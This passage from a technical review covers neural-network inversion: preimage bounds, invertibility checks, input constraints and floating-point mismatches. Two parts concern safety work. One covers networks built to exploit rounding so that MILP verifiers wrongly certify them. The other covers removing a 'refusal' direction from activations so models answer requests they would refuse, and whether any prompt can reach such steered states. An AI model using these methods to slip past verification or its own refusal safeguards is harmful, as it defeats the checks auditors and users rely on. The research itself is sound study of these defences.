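For y = 1 in the example, the two solutions are −2 and 2, so the outer set is the interval from −2 to 2. Any convex set containing both solutions must also contain every input between them. Splitting at x = 0 narrows the bounds on each side to a single point.

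Their algorithm, INVPROP, also uses the target to tighten the bounds on the hidden layers. For example, the unreachable target y = 2.5 requires h1 + h2 = 3.5. Neither hidden value can be above 3, so each must be at least 0.5. Both neurons are therefore on, which requires x ≥ 0.5 and −x ≥ 0.5. These conditions are contradictory, so the outer set is empty and no input gives 2.5. The LP relaxation of the big-M program with loose bounds could not prove this without splitting.

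Solving a MILP for every direction would give the tightest half-spaces but would take too long. An LP relaxation is faster and still gives valid bounds. INVPROP works with the LP's dual, a companion problem in which any permitted choice of variables gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum. It can therefore improve the bounds by gradient ascent on a GPU, without an LP solver, and stop at any time.

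The target can affect the bounds in every layer, and a tighter bound in one layer can help tighten others before and after it. INVPROP therefore passes through the network repeatedly. In one control problem, the repeated passes made the bounds on a hidden layer about 100 times narrower and the volume of the outer set about 10,000 times smaller.

The test problem was to find all the starting states from which a controller would steer a simple moving system into an obstacle ten steps later. The state has two numbers, and chaining ten steps gives a network of 21 layers. INVPROP took 18 seconds to compute a set that contains all these starting states and has 1.46 times the volume of the true preimage. The previous method, ReBreach-LP, took 43 seconds and returned a set about 4,000 times too large.

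Another experiment shows how much a convex shape can limit the result. The network has two inputs and two hidden layers of 200 neurons, and was trained to recognise inputs unlike its training data. Kotha and colleagues computed the set of inputs that it treats as familiar:

| Method | Volume compared with the true preimage | Time |
|---|---|---|
| MILP, one convex shape | 1.47 times | 26 minutes |
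| INVPROP, one convex shape | 4.39 times | 4 seconds |
| INVPROP, domain split into four | 1.14 times | 12 seconds |

The true set is not convex, so dividing the domain into quarters improved the result more than solving the MILP for the whole domain did.

Kotha and colleagues also applied the method to an object detector with 167,000 neurons and 8,112 input values. They aimed to prove that small changes to an image could not cause an error, by showing that the set of harmful changes is empty. On 116 of the harder problems, α,β-CROWN proved 48 alone and 54 with INVPROP. They used the target to tighten the bounds on only the last two intermediate layers, because the work of refining every layer grows with the square of the network's depth. For inputs with many dimensions, they expect the method to work best for simple boxes, which need only two half-spaces per dimension.

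### Unions of polytopes: PREMAP and PREMAP2

Zhang and colleagues' tool, PREMAP, computes inner and outer approximations of the preimage, each made of many non-overlapping polytopes. It bounds the network's output with linear functions, estimates how much of the preimage it has missed or how much extra it has included, and splits the part of the domain with the largest error. It can split either an input's range or a ReLU. The current set is a valid approximation at every stage.

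On the parking task, PREMAP covered an average of 94.5% of the exact preimage with four polytopes in about a second. For the aircraft networks, it covered 90.8% with 15 polytopes in 11 seconds, while the exact method needed 131 polytopes and 106 minutes. The outer sets for the aircraft networks took one second to compute and were about 4% too large.

Björklund and colleagues released an improved version, PREMAP2, in 2025. It chooses which ReLU to split by estimating how much error each split would remove. It also passes the consequences of a split backwards, so fixing a neuron as on, for example, can narrow the possible values in earlier layers and at the input.

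They compared the two versions on three simulated control tasks, with a limit of ten minutes and a goal of covering at least 75% of the preimage. Both versions had to split on ReLUs:

| Controller | Covered by PREMAP | Time | Covered by PREMAP2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 49% | 10 minutes | 75% | 30 seconds |
| Cart and pole | 27% | 10 minutes | 78% | 21 seconds |
| Dubinsrejoin | 0% | 10 minutes | 47% | 10 minutes |

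This comparison understates how well the original works on networks with few inputs. Zhang and colleagues had already covered 75% of the Dubinsrejoin preimage over the same input range in about three minutes by splitting on inputs instead of ReLUs. Splitting on ReLUs is more useful when there are many inputs, as with images.

For images, Björklund and colleagues used traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, let the pixels in a small rectangle take any colour, and looked for the patches that leave the network's label unchanged. Within ten minutes, PREMAP2 covered at least 90% of these patches for 85% of the problems on a fully connected network and 70% on a convolutional one, compared with 50% and 36% for PREMAP. Patches near the centre were harder to cover, probably because the sign is there.

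PREMAP2 also handled the network from Kotha and colleagues' experiment with unfamiliar inputs. It took 6.9 seconds to find an inner set covering 90% of the inputs that the network classifies as familiar, and 2.9 seconds to find an outer set at most 10% too large. The network certainly classifies inputs in the inner set as familiar and certainly doesn't classify those outside the outer set as familiar, so only a narrow band between the two sets remains undecided.

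The percentages are estimates because both tools measure volume by random sampling. The guarantees about individual inputs don't depend on the samples, so an input in the inner set reaches the target even if the estimated coverage is wrong. PREMAP2 adds confidence intervals for the volumes. With 2,000 samples, most were less than one percentage point wide.

Like most verification benchmarks, these image tests started from a known image, and at most 36 of its 1,024 pixels could change. Most patches left the label unchanged, so the preimage filled most of the permitted region. When the image is unknown, the solutions may fill only a tiny part of the domain.

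An exact target is also a problem for inner sets. The preimage of y = 1 in the example is two points, which have no length, so the percentage covered is undefined. Linear bounds can certify these points only if the bounds are exact there. Accepting any y between 0.9 and 1.1 gives the preimage some length, but it then includes inputs that only approximately reach the target. Outer sets don't have this problem, since a half-space can exclude inputs whether or not the preimage has any volume.

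### Searching for two inputs with the same output

Computing a preimage tells us which inputs lead to one particular state. Cui, Bertalan and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming*, instead ask whether a network gives different outputs for all the inputs in a region. They put two copies of the network into one MILP, with inputs x and x′, and solve

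maximise ‖x − x′‖ subject to f(x) = f(x′), with x and x′ both in the region.

If the maximum is zero, no two inputs in the region share an output, and the network is invertible there. Otherwise, the solver returns two inputs that share an output. For the example network over its full domain, the maximum is 6, because x = 3 and x′ = −3 both give y = 2. If f is only the hidden layer, the maximum is zero, since x always equals h1 − h2.

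Each ReLU needs two 0/1 variables, one for each copy, so the number of on/off combinations is the square of the number for a single copy. The distance also needs 0/1 variables. Cui and colleagues mostly measure it as the largest difference in any one input, and to maximise this, the solver must choose which input differs most and in which direction. With n ReLUs and m inputs, the program has 2(n + m) 0/1 variables in total.

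The program measures two distances around a chosen input. The first is the radius of the largest region in which the network is invertible, which is found by bisection, testing a radius and then trying a larger or smaller one. The second is the distance to the nearest other input with the same output. For x = 2 in the example, the first distance is 1, because inputs just below x = 1 all share an output. The second is 4, because the only other input that gives y = 1 is x = −2.

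The first experiment used a random network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of 10 ReLUs. The network was invertible within a radius of 0.322 around x = −1, and no other input within 0.553 of −1 gave the same output as −1. Around x = −1.8, the network was invertible only within 0.157, so a radius certified around one input may not hold around another.

The second experiment used the Brusselator, a standard model of an oscillating chemical reaction. Its equations allow only one past for each present state, but simulating them in discrete time steps can create others. For some settings, Cui and colleagues found that every state on the simulated cycle had three possible predecessors, one on the cycle and two elsewhere. They trained ReLU networks to predict the next state and used the MILP to find the nearest false predecessor. Smaller time steps moved the points where invertibility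 fails farther away.

### An input that works may not be the one that was used

Suppose someone runs the example network on x = −2 and records only y = 1. A solver may return x = 2. Running the network forward on x = 2 also gives y = 1, which proves that x = 2 belongs to the preimage but not that it was the original input. No method can recover the original from y alone, because both inputs give exactly the same output.

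The hidden state would have been enough to identify the input here, since only one input produces (0, 2). In many networks, more than one input can produce the same hidden state. For example, the first layer of Fischetti and Jo's smallest digit classifier reduces 784 pixels to eight values. The solver's objective and search order determine which of the possible images it returns.

We can adapt Cui and colleagues' second distance to test whether a reconstruction is unique. After finding one solution, we fix it and use the solver to find the solution farthest from it. If the original input was in the domain, a greatest distance of zero means that the reconstruction is the original, and a greatest distance of 0.01 means that the original is within 0.01 of the reconstruction. The solver searches for one input instead of two. A network can pass this test for one state even if it isn't invertible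 elsewhere. For y = 1, starting from x = 2, the greatest distance is 4.

When the input has many pixels, it may be more useful to examine them one at a time. Half-space bounds like those of Kotha and colleagues can bound each pixel's value over all the solutions. If a pixel's lower and upper bounds are both 0.3, it was 0.3 in the original image, even if the rest of the image is unknown. A wide range is harder to interpret, because the solutions may really differ or the bounds may just be loose.

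Even if every hidden state comes from exactly one input, two very different inputs might produce states that differ by only a billionth, and a recorded state may be rounded too coarsely to distinguish them. To account for this, we can replace f(x) = f(x′) with a constraint that the two states differ by at most some ε in each value. For the example's hidden layer, the two inputs can then differ by at most 2ε, so a small error in the state causes only a small error in the input. For the output y, the same program would still find pairs as far apart as 3 and −3.

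Even when several inputs are possible, they may all share a property. Cui and colleagues extend their program to two networks, such as an original and a pruned version, to test whether one network's output determines the other's. They search for two inputs with the same output in the first network and the largest possible difference in the second. The second network could also compute a property of the input that we want to recover. If we fix y = 1 in the example and let the second network compute h1 + h2, the largest difference is zero. The recorded output therefore determines that the absolute value of x was 2, but not its sign.

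## Restricting the answer to inputs the network can receive

The preimages computed so far consist of real-valued inputs, but most deployed networks accept only restricted values, such as bits, bytes or 8-bit pixels. A solver can therefore return an input that satisfies every equation but that the network could never receive. Extra constraints exclude such answers, though some slow the search considerably. Rounding causes a further mismatch between the solver and the network, because neither calculates with exact real numbers.

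### Half a bit

The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. As a ReLU gate, it is p + q − 2·ReLU(p + q − 1). Suppose we ask for a bit p such that p XOR p = 1. No such bit exists, because p can't differ from itself. But if we set q = p, the formula becomes

2p − 2·ReLU(2p − 1),

which rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at p = 1. Over the real numbers, the equation has exactly one solution, p = 0.5.

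Running the network forward on 0.5 gives 1, so a forward pass alone doesn't expose the mistake. If we declare p to be a 0/1 variable, the solver correctly reports that there is no solution.

In a larger circuit, a value of 0.5 can pass through many gates unchanged. NOT turns 0.5 into 0.5, and the XOR of 0.5 with either 0 or 1 is also 0.5. When two such values meet at another XOR gate, the result is an ordinary 1, and the later layers show no sign of the fractional values.

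Networks that read bytes have the same problem, because they first have to split each byte into bits. For a byte v, the highest bit is ReLU(v − 127) − ReLU(v − 128), which is 0 for whole numbers up to 127 and 1 from 128 upwards, but 0.5 at v = 127.5. The network that computes MD5 reads bytes, so a real-valued solution for it might not correspond to any string.

Only the inputs need to be restricted. If they are bits, every gate outputs a bit, so the hidden values need no integer variables beyond the usual one for each unstable ReLU.

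### What each constraint costs

Limits on an input's range are linear constraints, and they usually make the search faster because narrower ranges give tighter bounds on every neuron. In *Mixed Integer Neural Inverse Design*, Ansari, Seidel and Babaei include the limits on a design when they compute these bounds, and report that this makes more neurons stable.

Restricting inputs to whole numbers takes more computation. An 8-bit pixel has the value k/255, where k is a whole number from 0 to 255, so each pixel needs an integer variable. The LP relaxation ignores this requirement until the solver splits on k. Suppose the example network accepts only whole numbers and the target is y = 1.5. For positive x, the LP returns x = 2.5, and the solver splits the problem into x ≤ 2, where y is at most 1, and x ≥ 3, where y is at least 2. Neither branch has a solution. The same happens for negative x,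 so no whole number gives 1.5.

That proof needed few splits, but whole-number inputs can make even a single linear equation slow to rule out. Suppose a neuron adds 41 black-or-white pixels, each with weight 2, and the target is 41. The sum is always even, so there is no solution. Basic branch and bound doesn't check for this. Whatever values it assigns to the first 20 pixels, fractional values for the other 21 can still make up the total, so it has to go through more than a million branches. A solver that checks for common divisors would rule out this example, but it can miss similar contradictions when the weights are uneven.

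Language models receive tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and look up a vector for each one. A MILP can represent the choice of token with a one-hot code, in which each position in the text has one 0/1 variable per vocabulary entry and exactly one of these variables is 1. The vector at that position is then the sum of the vocabulary's vectors, each multiplied by its variable, which is linear in the variables. A text of ten tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 needs 500,000 of these variables.

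The relaxation of a one-hot code allows mixtures that match no text, such as half of one word's vector plus half of another's. Repeatedly halving the vocabulary is a better way to remove them than splitting on a single variable. With 50,000 words, halving isolates a single word after at most 16 splits, while setting one variable to 0 rules out only one word.

Inputs can also depend on one another. If one input is the total of several others, a linear equation is enough. A limit such as |x1 − x2| ≤ 0.2 takes two linear inequalities. The opposite requirement, |x1 − x2| ≥ 0.2, is harder to handle because the permitted set has two separate parts, and the solver needs a 0/1 variable to choose between them. A rule such as "if the applicant holds a licence, the age is at least 18" can reuse an existing variable t, which is 1 for applicants with a licence and 0 for the rest. The constraint is then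 age ≥ 18t.

### Why rounding a real solution can destroy it

Leaving out the integer variables, solving for real numbers and rounding the answer can change the network's output. For the XOR question, rounding 0.5 in either direction changes the output from 1 to 0. In the example network, rounding x = 2.5 changes the output from 1.5 to 1 or 2.

Image classifiers tolerate rounding better. Moving a pixel to the nearest of its 256 levels changes it by at most 1/510. If the absolute weights of a first-layer neuron add up to 10, its pre-activation changes by at most 0.02. The label may well stay the same, but the rounded image probably won't reproduce a hidden state exactly.

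Rounding can also violate constraints that link inputs. If three layers of ink must have a total thickness of 30, the solution 10.4, 10.4 and 9.2 rounds to 10, 10 and 9, which add up to 29. Trying every combination of rounding up and down isn't reliable either, because n inputs give up to 2ⁿ combinations and the best whole-number solution may not be among them.

### Designs that a machine can make

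These constraints matter in inverse design, where an answer is useless if nobody can manufacture it. Ansari and colleagues used the big-M encoding for their performance-predicting networks, added manufacturing limits as constraints, and solved the resulting programs with Gurobi.

| Task | Hidden layers | Constraints on the design | Average MILP time per target | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
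| Print shades of grey with 4 inks | 4 layers of 100 | Ink amounts between 0 and 1 | 256 s | Gradient descent: slightly larger error, 62 s |
| Print shades of grey with 44 inks | 2 layers of 50 | Ink amounts between 0 and 1 | 840 s | Gradient descent: poor results for many targets, 99 s |
| Move the tip of a soft robot to a point | 2 layers of 128 | Limits on stretching and bending, and an obstacle to avoid | 9.2 s, error 0 | Gradient descent: error 0.0308, 84.5 s |
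| Make a particle that scatters light in a given way | Layers of 100, 50 and 100 | Four shells, each 0 to 70 nm thick in steps of 10 nm | 44 s, error 19.47 | Rounding the best real-valued design: error 30.30 |
| Print a colour with stacked layers of ink | 3 layers of 50 | 11 whole numbers that add up to 30 | 40 s, error 1.14 | Rounding the best real-valued design: error 1.72 |

The errors are L1 distances between the network's prediction and the target, and each task has its own scale. In the last two tasks, rounding increased the error by more than 50%.

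The running times are not a fair comparison, because the MILP solver ran on a cluster with 256 processor cores and gradient descent ran on a single GPU. They also exclude the time spent computing bounds, which was between 3.5 seconds and about five and a half minutes per network.

For the printing tasks, gradient descent started from 50 random designs for each of 901 shades. It worked almost as well as the MILP with 4 inks, but poorly with 44. Starting from a sensible guess about the total amount of ink helped a lot, though the MILP was still more accurate. A third method, the tandem network, trains a second network to map a target directly to a design. It produced designs for all 901 shades in under a second, but with much larger errors.

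Another advantage of the solver in the robot example is that every solution meets the limits, because the MILP includes them as constraints. Gradient descent treats each limit as a penalty, and someone has to choose its weight. But the solver enforces only the constraints it is given. The obstacle constraint applied only to the robot's corner points, so an edge between two of them could in principle still cross the obstacle.

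Ansari and colleagues also used the MILP to choose materials. Each of 44 inks had a 0/1 variable q that capped its amount, and the q's could add up to at most 2, so the solver chose up to two inks and their amounts together. Because the same pair had to reproduce six colours from a painting, the program contained six copies of the network. The solver took 83 minutes to find the best pair and prove that no other was better. In a similar test with a single target colour, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters its best candidates, was slower and less accurate overall.

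Some of these problems are small enough for simpler methods. Four shells with eight possible thicknesses each allow only 4,096 designs, so a computer could have tried them all. There are about 848 million ways to divide 30 layers among 11 inks, which is still few enough to try with such a small network.

The MILP solver inverted a network with 12 hidden layers of 50 neurons in less than a minute, but proving that a solution was the best became impractical beyond about four layers of 150. For larger networks, the researchers used gradient descent to find good designs and the MILP's relaxation to calculate a limit on how much better any design could be. This works only when the design has no combinatorial constraints, because gradient descent would usually violate them.

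A machine also makes small errors when it builds a design. For a surface covered with tiny cylinders, Ansari and colleagues let each of eight dimensions shift by up to 0.001 and used the MILP to find the worst result. Among designs that were almost equally good without errors, one was far less sensitive to them than the rest. Each test took about a minute, after 3.64 hours spent computing bounds.

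### When "off" means almost off

Solvers use floating-point numbers, which store a limited number of digits, so they have to accept solutions that satisfy the constraints only approximately. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives default tolerances of 10⁻⁶ for constraints and 10⁻⁵ for whole-number variables. A 0/1 variable with a value of 0.00001 therefore counts as 0.

This matters when the bounds in the big-M encoding are very large. Suppose a neuron has bounds of −10⁶ and 10⁶ and a pre-activation of −3, so its output h should be 0. Its upper inequalities are h ≤ 10⁶·z and h ≤ −3 + 10⁶(1 − z). If z = 10⁻⁵, the first allows h to be as large as 10, and the second allows far more. The solver treats the neuron as off, but the next layer can receive a value of 10 from it. Gurobi's manual gives nearly the same example in its warning about large constants.

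Gurobi calls such a leak "trickle flow" and has a setting, *IntegralityFocus*, meant to reduce it. Users can also lower the whole-number tolerance, *IntFeasTol*. Setting it to its minimum, 10⁻⁹, would reduce the leak in this example from 10 to 0.001, but very tight tolerances can make the solver much slower.

Tight bounds are a better remedy because the leak is at most the upper bound times the tolerance. A hidden neuron in the example network has an upper bound of 3, so it can leak only 0.00003. We can also round every z to 0 or 1 after the search, fix these values and solve the resulting LP. If z is exactly 0, then h ≤ 0 and the leak disappears. If the new LP has no solution, the solver's answer depended on the tolerance, and the search has to continue with other patterns.

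Solvers also enforce integer constraints only to within a tolerance, so a bit may come back as 0.00001 instead of 0, and a circuit can amplify the error. If both inputs of an XOR gate are 0.00001, its output is about 0.00002. After 16 gates in a row that each double the error, a bit that should be 0 has a value of about 0.66, which rounds to 1. We should therefore round integer inputs to whole numbers before relying on anything computed from them.

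### The network rounds as well

A MILP describes a network that calculates exactly, but the deployed network rounds after almost every operation, so its result can depend on the order of the operations. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, give the example of 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰. Working from left to right in double precision gives 0, because 2020 is too small to change 10²⁰. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 2020 gives 2020.

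Because of these differences, a solver can rule out an input that does exist for the network that actually runs. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested a MILP verifier's results against five ways of running the same image classifiers in PyTorch. In 82 of 320 cases, they found a permitted image that the running network misclassified, although the verifier had ruled out any such image. The count ranged from 8 to 32 of 64 cases, depending on how the software carried out the calculation. The verifier's result only just held for the test images, so these figures are not an error rate for ordinary queries.

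Someone can design a network to cause these errors outside borderline cases too. Zombori and colleagues built networks in which a rounding error changes the behaviour for a whole range of inputs. With three different MILP solvers, the verifier reported that no input would produce a certain label, when many did. Adding very small random changes to the weights prevented this attack, but the researchers expect that others are possible.

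Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined how much this matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. He tested a certifier that calculates exactly and assumes that the network does too. For three ordinary image classifiers, he found inputs that contradicted the certifier's guarantees, but only with changes to the image of about two millionths or less. When he restricted the inputs to 8-bit images and used changes of the usual size, he found no contradictions, though his search couldn't rule them out.

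However, the restriction didn't help when an adversary had chosen the weights. With altered versions of the three networks, which were almost as accurate as the originals, Murray found 8-bit images that contradicted 24, 204 and 370 of the guarantees. So an auditor who receives a network from an untrusted source can't assume that rounding is harmless.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, still see a significant gap between verification theory and how tools implement it. Researchers have tried several ways to close the gap.

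Murray calculates how far rounding can move the network's output and requires that much extra margin. His certifier takes milliseconds per input and rejected every guarantee for which he had found a contradiction. The same idea would work for inversion. Suppose rounding can change each value of a hidden state by at most D. To prove that no input brings the network, as run with rounding, within 0.01 of a target state, it is enough to prove that no input brings it within 0.01 + D in exact arithmetic. The solver's own rounding needs a similar allowance.

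Jia and Rinard discuss MILP solvers that use exact fractions but expect them to be too slow for networks. The solvers' results would also be valid only for a network that calculated exactly. A solver that always rounds in the safe direction would be more practical, but its proofs would still depend on the order in which the network's software performs its operations.

Another approach is to analyse the program that runs the network instead of the network's equations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such tasks. In its basic configuration, ESBMC gave no wrong answers but settled only 162 tasks. It ran out of time on 539 and out of memory on 211. CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones.

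Networks that use only whole numbers avoid most of the difficulty, because adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order as long as the totals don't overflow. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas encode such networks bit for bit as the processor runs them.

### Running the answer through the real network

When a solver returns an input, a simple check catches most of these errors:

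1. Convert the input to the form that the network really receives, such as a string of bytes or an 8-bit image file.
2. Run it through the deployed software, including any preprocessing, on the same kind of hardware.
3. Compare the resulting output or hidden state with the target, using a tolerance chosen in advance.

The first step would expose p = 0.5 in the XOR example, because no bit can store it. The other steps catch leaks from the big-M encoding, rounding errors and mistakes in the equations. For example, the network may subtract an average brightness from every image before the first layer, and the MILP may omit this subtraction.

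If the check succeeds, the solver's reliability doesn't matter, so the more elaborate methods above are mainly useful for proving that no input exists. If the check fails, another input may still work.

### Inputs that look natural

An admissible input can still be unlike anything the network would receive in practice. An image of random noise is a valid file, and some of the images that a SAT solver recovered from a binarised digit classifier looked nothing like digits. Such an image is a correct answer if we only want to know whether any input can produce a hidden state, but to reconstruct a photograph that somebody used, we need a way to prefer natural images.

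One simple option is to minimise the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. This is easy to write as a linear program, with one extra variable for each of the 1,512 neighbouring pairs in an image of 28 by 28 pixels. But the method relies only on natural images being smooth, and a blank grey image has a lower sum than any photograph.

A stronger assumption is that the input is an image that a generative model can produce. Huchette and colleagues describe generative adversarial networks, which train a generator to produce artificial images and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. If G(w) is the image that the generator produces from the latent code w, we can require x = G(w) and search over w instead of over all images. If the generator also uses ReLUs, attaching it to the front of the classifier gives one larger ReLU network, and the big-M encoding works as before.

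The digit generator that Lei and colleagues inverted has 20 inputs and 60 hidden neurons. Attaching it to Fischetti and Jo's smallest classifier would reduce the free inputs from 784 to 20 but increase the hidden ReLUs from 24 to 84, not counting any in the generator's output layer. The search might therefore become faster or slower.

The result also depends on how well the generator covers the natural inputs. Suppose we believe that natural inputs to the example network lie between 1 and 2, so we use the generator x = 1 + w, with w between 0 and 1. For y = 1, the solver returns only x = 2. If the real input was −2, the generator has excluded it, and the wrong answer looks unique. For y = 1.5, the solver finds no solution, but this shows only that the generator can't produce one, since x = 2.5 gives that output.

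The latent code needs limits too, because a generator can produce strange images from codes unlike those it was trained on. Training codes often come from a normal distribution. If a code has 20 numbers and each must be within two standard deviations of the average, only about 39% of codes from that distribution meet all the limits. Limits of three standard deviations would keep about 95%, but they would also allow unusual combinations of extreme values.

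The discriminator is meant to recognise real images, so we could constrain the answer, perhaps more directly, by requiring its score to be above some threshold. The solver would then accept any image that passes, including those the discriminator misclassifies as real. An exact search over all images is likely to find such images.

Even a good generator is hard to combine with 8-bit pixels. With 20 inputs, its images lie on pieces with at most 20 dimensions in a 784-dimensional space, so their pixel values are almost never all whole numbers. We can let x be a separate 8-bit image and require each pixel to be close to the corresponding pixel of G(w). An allowance of half a brightness level covers rounding, but the generator probably can't match a real photograph that closely. A larger allowance may let the photograph fit, but it also lets the solver add faint noise that produces the target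 state, even if G(w) alone would not.

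## Whether any prompt reaches the altered states of a language model

A language model's inputs are prompts, which are sequences of tokens. Researchers often change a model's hidden state directly instead of changing the prompt, then observe how the model's text changes. If no prompt can produce the altered state, researchers may learn little from the experiment about what users can make the model do.

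### Steering by adding a vector

Most language models are transformers. They turn each token into a vector, and every layer then updates the vector at each position using the vectors at that position and earlier ones. A hidden state here is the vector at one position after one layer.

Activation steering adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by a strength λ, to the hidden state at every position. Researchers usually find v by averaging the hidden states at one layer for each of two sets of prompts, then subtracting one average from the other. When the two sets are harmful and harmless requests, the result is a "refusal" direction, and removing it from the hidden states can make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

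Some researchers treat this as evidence that safety training is fragile. That conclusion is fair when someone can edit hidden states, as anyone who downloads the model's weights can. Chat service users can only type text, so the conclusion applies to them only if some prompt has the same effect.

In the example network, x = 1 gives the hidden state (1, 0) and the output y = 0. Steering by adding (0, 1) changes the state to (1, 1) and the output to 1. Adding (2, 3) instead changes the state to (3, 3) and the output to 5. Both steered states are unrealisable, meaning that no input produces them. An output of 1 is still possible without steering, at x = 2, but an output of 5 is not, because no input gives more than 2.

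A solver proves these facts easily for the example, but the encodings for ReLU networks don't apply to most language models. These models usually use smooth activation functions such as GELU instead of ReLU, and their attention layers multiply together quantities that each depend on the prompt. They are also too large for the solvers. The smallest model in the steering tests below has about 500 million parameters, while the largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million. Researchers therefore rely on general proofs, token-by-token searches and experiments.

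### Recovering a prompt from its hidden states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts to a standard transformer language model almost surely never produce the same hidden state at their last positions.

Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between the prompts' last states as a function of the model's weights. If every component of the model is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point, then so is this distance. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. They construct one set of weights that gives the two prompts different states, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore give the prompts different states with probability 1. A step of gradient descent cannot map a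 region of weights with volume into a set of measure zero, so the probability that the two states are equal is still zero after any fixed number of steps. The number of prompts is finite, so the result holds for all of them at once.

A single neuron shows why the activation function has to be smooth. Suppose it computes ReLU(wx) and receives x = 1 or x = 2. Every negative weight w gives 0 for both inputs. If w is equally likely to be positive or negative, half of all random weights therefore produce a collision. With tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, the two outputs are equal only if w is 0. The theorem therefore doesn't cover ReLU networks, but Nikolaou and colleagues report that the activation functions of modern language models meet the condition.

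They also looked for collisions directly by comparing the last states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none in any model they tested. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer, a thousand times their threshold for a collision.

However, the theorem assumes exact arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. If each number is stored in 16 bits, there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible hidden states. There are more possible prompts of 4,000 tokens than that, so some of them must share the same last hidden state. As with MD5, knowing that such prompts exist doesn't help anyone find them.

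Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from one layer's hidden states at every position. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so SipIt works from left to right. It tries tokens in the first position until one makes the model produce the recorded state, keeps that token, and does the same for the next position.

Recovering a 20-token prompt one token at a time, with a vocabulary of 50,000, takes at most a million trials, compared with 50,000²⁰ for a search through whole prompts. SipIt also uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying the tokens in random order took about 65 minutes.

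Unlike a chain of linear programs, SipIt considers only realisable states, because it runs the model forward on every candidate. It also tolerates noise if the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states. But it needs the states at every position. The last state alone almost surely identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient way to recover the prompt from it.

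### Why steered states match no prompt

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, adapt this proof to steering. They replace the distance between the states of two prompts with the distance between a steered state of one prompt and an ordinary state of another. They then show that this distance isn't zero for all weights, so it is almost surely not zero for a trained model. They prove this for three kinds of steering vector:

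- **Random vectors.** The steered state almost surely matches no state that any prompt produces, at any position.
- **Differences between averages.** The same holds for the vectors that researchers normally use, if each set contains at least two prompts. With one prompt in each set, v would be the exact difference between two states, so adding it to one would give the other.
- **Vectors chosen to cause a match.** Someone can pick a v that moves one state exactly onto another, but the states at the next position almost surely differ.

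The proof for averages assumes that the prompts in a set never all have the same token at the same position. Chat models usually put every prompt into a template that begins with the same tokens, so the assumption as stated fails for them. At least part of the proof works under a weaker assumption, so the theorem may still hold.

Mishra and colleagues tested three chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They steered the models with one vector that suppresses refusal and another that gives the model an "evil" persona, using ten prompts for each vector. SipIt recovered the original prompts from the ordinary hidden states, but with the steered states it failed at the first token for every prompt and model.

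The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens can produce only 128,000 states there, and SipIt can check them all. If none match, no prompt reproduces the steered states position by position. A longer prompt might still produce them after some extra text, but the number of texts to try grows exponentially with their length.

Mishra and colleagues then chose the token with the closest state at each position. This usually recovered the original prompt, and running the model on the chosen tokens always produced the unsteered behaviour. Similarly, in the example network, the realisable states nearest to (1, 1) give y = 0 instead of 1.

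They also put a steered response in the prompt and asked the Llama model to copy it. The model copied it word for word, but its hidden states at those words still didn't match the steered ones. The same text can therefore come from different internal states.

### What counting alone proves

Much of this follows from counting. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length accepts finitely many prompts, so its prompts produce finitely many hidden states. There are infinitely many real vectors, so a vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being one of those states. This needs no theorem about transformers. (The earlier argument from dimension was different, because it applied even when the inputs could be any real numbers.)

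If the example network accepts only whole numbers from −3 to 3, it has seven realisable hidden states. The state (2.01, 0) is not one of them, but it gives y = 1.01, almost the same output as (2, 0). Adding a tiny amount of random noise to a language model's hidden state makes the state unreachable in the same sense, even if the noise never changes a word of the output. The SipIt test also can't distinguish such noise from effective steering, since it would fail for any added vector that is larger than its tolerance and not equal to a difference between two tokens' states.

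The theorem about averages goes beyond counting. Researchers compute steering vectors from the model's own hidden states, so a steered state could conceivably match another prompt's state for some systematic reason. The theorem rules this out for all weights except a set of measure zero.

Rounding weakens the counting argument for a single position, because there can be more possible long prompts than hidden states made of 16-bit numbers. It barely affects the argument for a whole sequence. In Llama-3.1-8B, each extra token adds about 17 bits to the prompt but 65,536 bits to the sequence of hidden states, so nearly all sequences remain unreachable. Mishra and colleagues' theorems don't cover rounded arithmetic, but their test on a Llama model with 4-bit weights gave similar results.

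The theorems also do not cover soft prompts, arbitrary vectors a researcher feeds to the model in place of token vectors. Soft prompts vary continuously, so there are infinitely many of them. A service that accepts only text cannot take them as input.

The largest open question is how close a prompt's states can come to steered ones. The theorems rule out only exact equality, and Mishra and colleagues leave the question to future work. Even a small distance would not show that the states have similar effects, because later layers may amplify some differences and suppress others.

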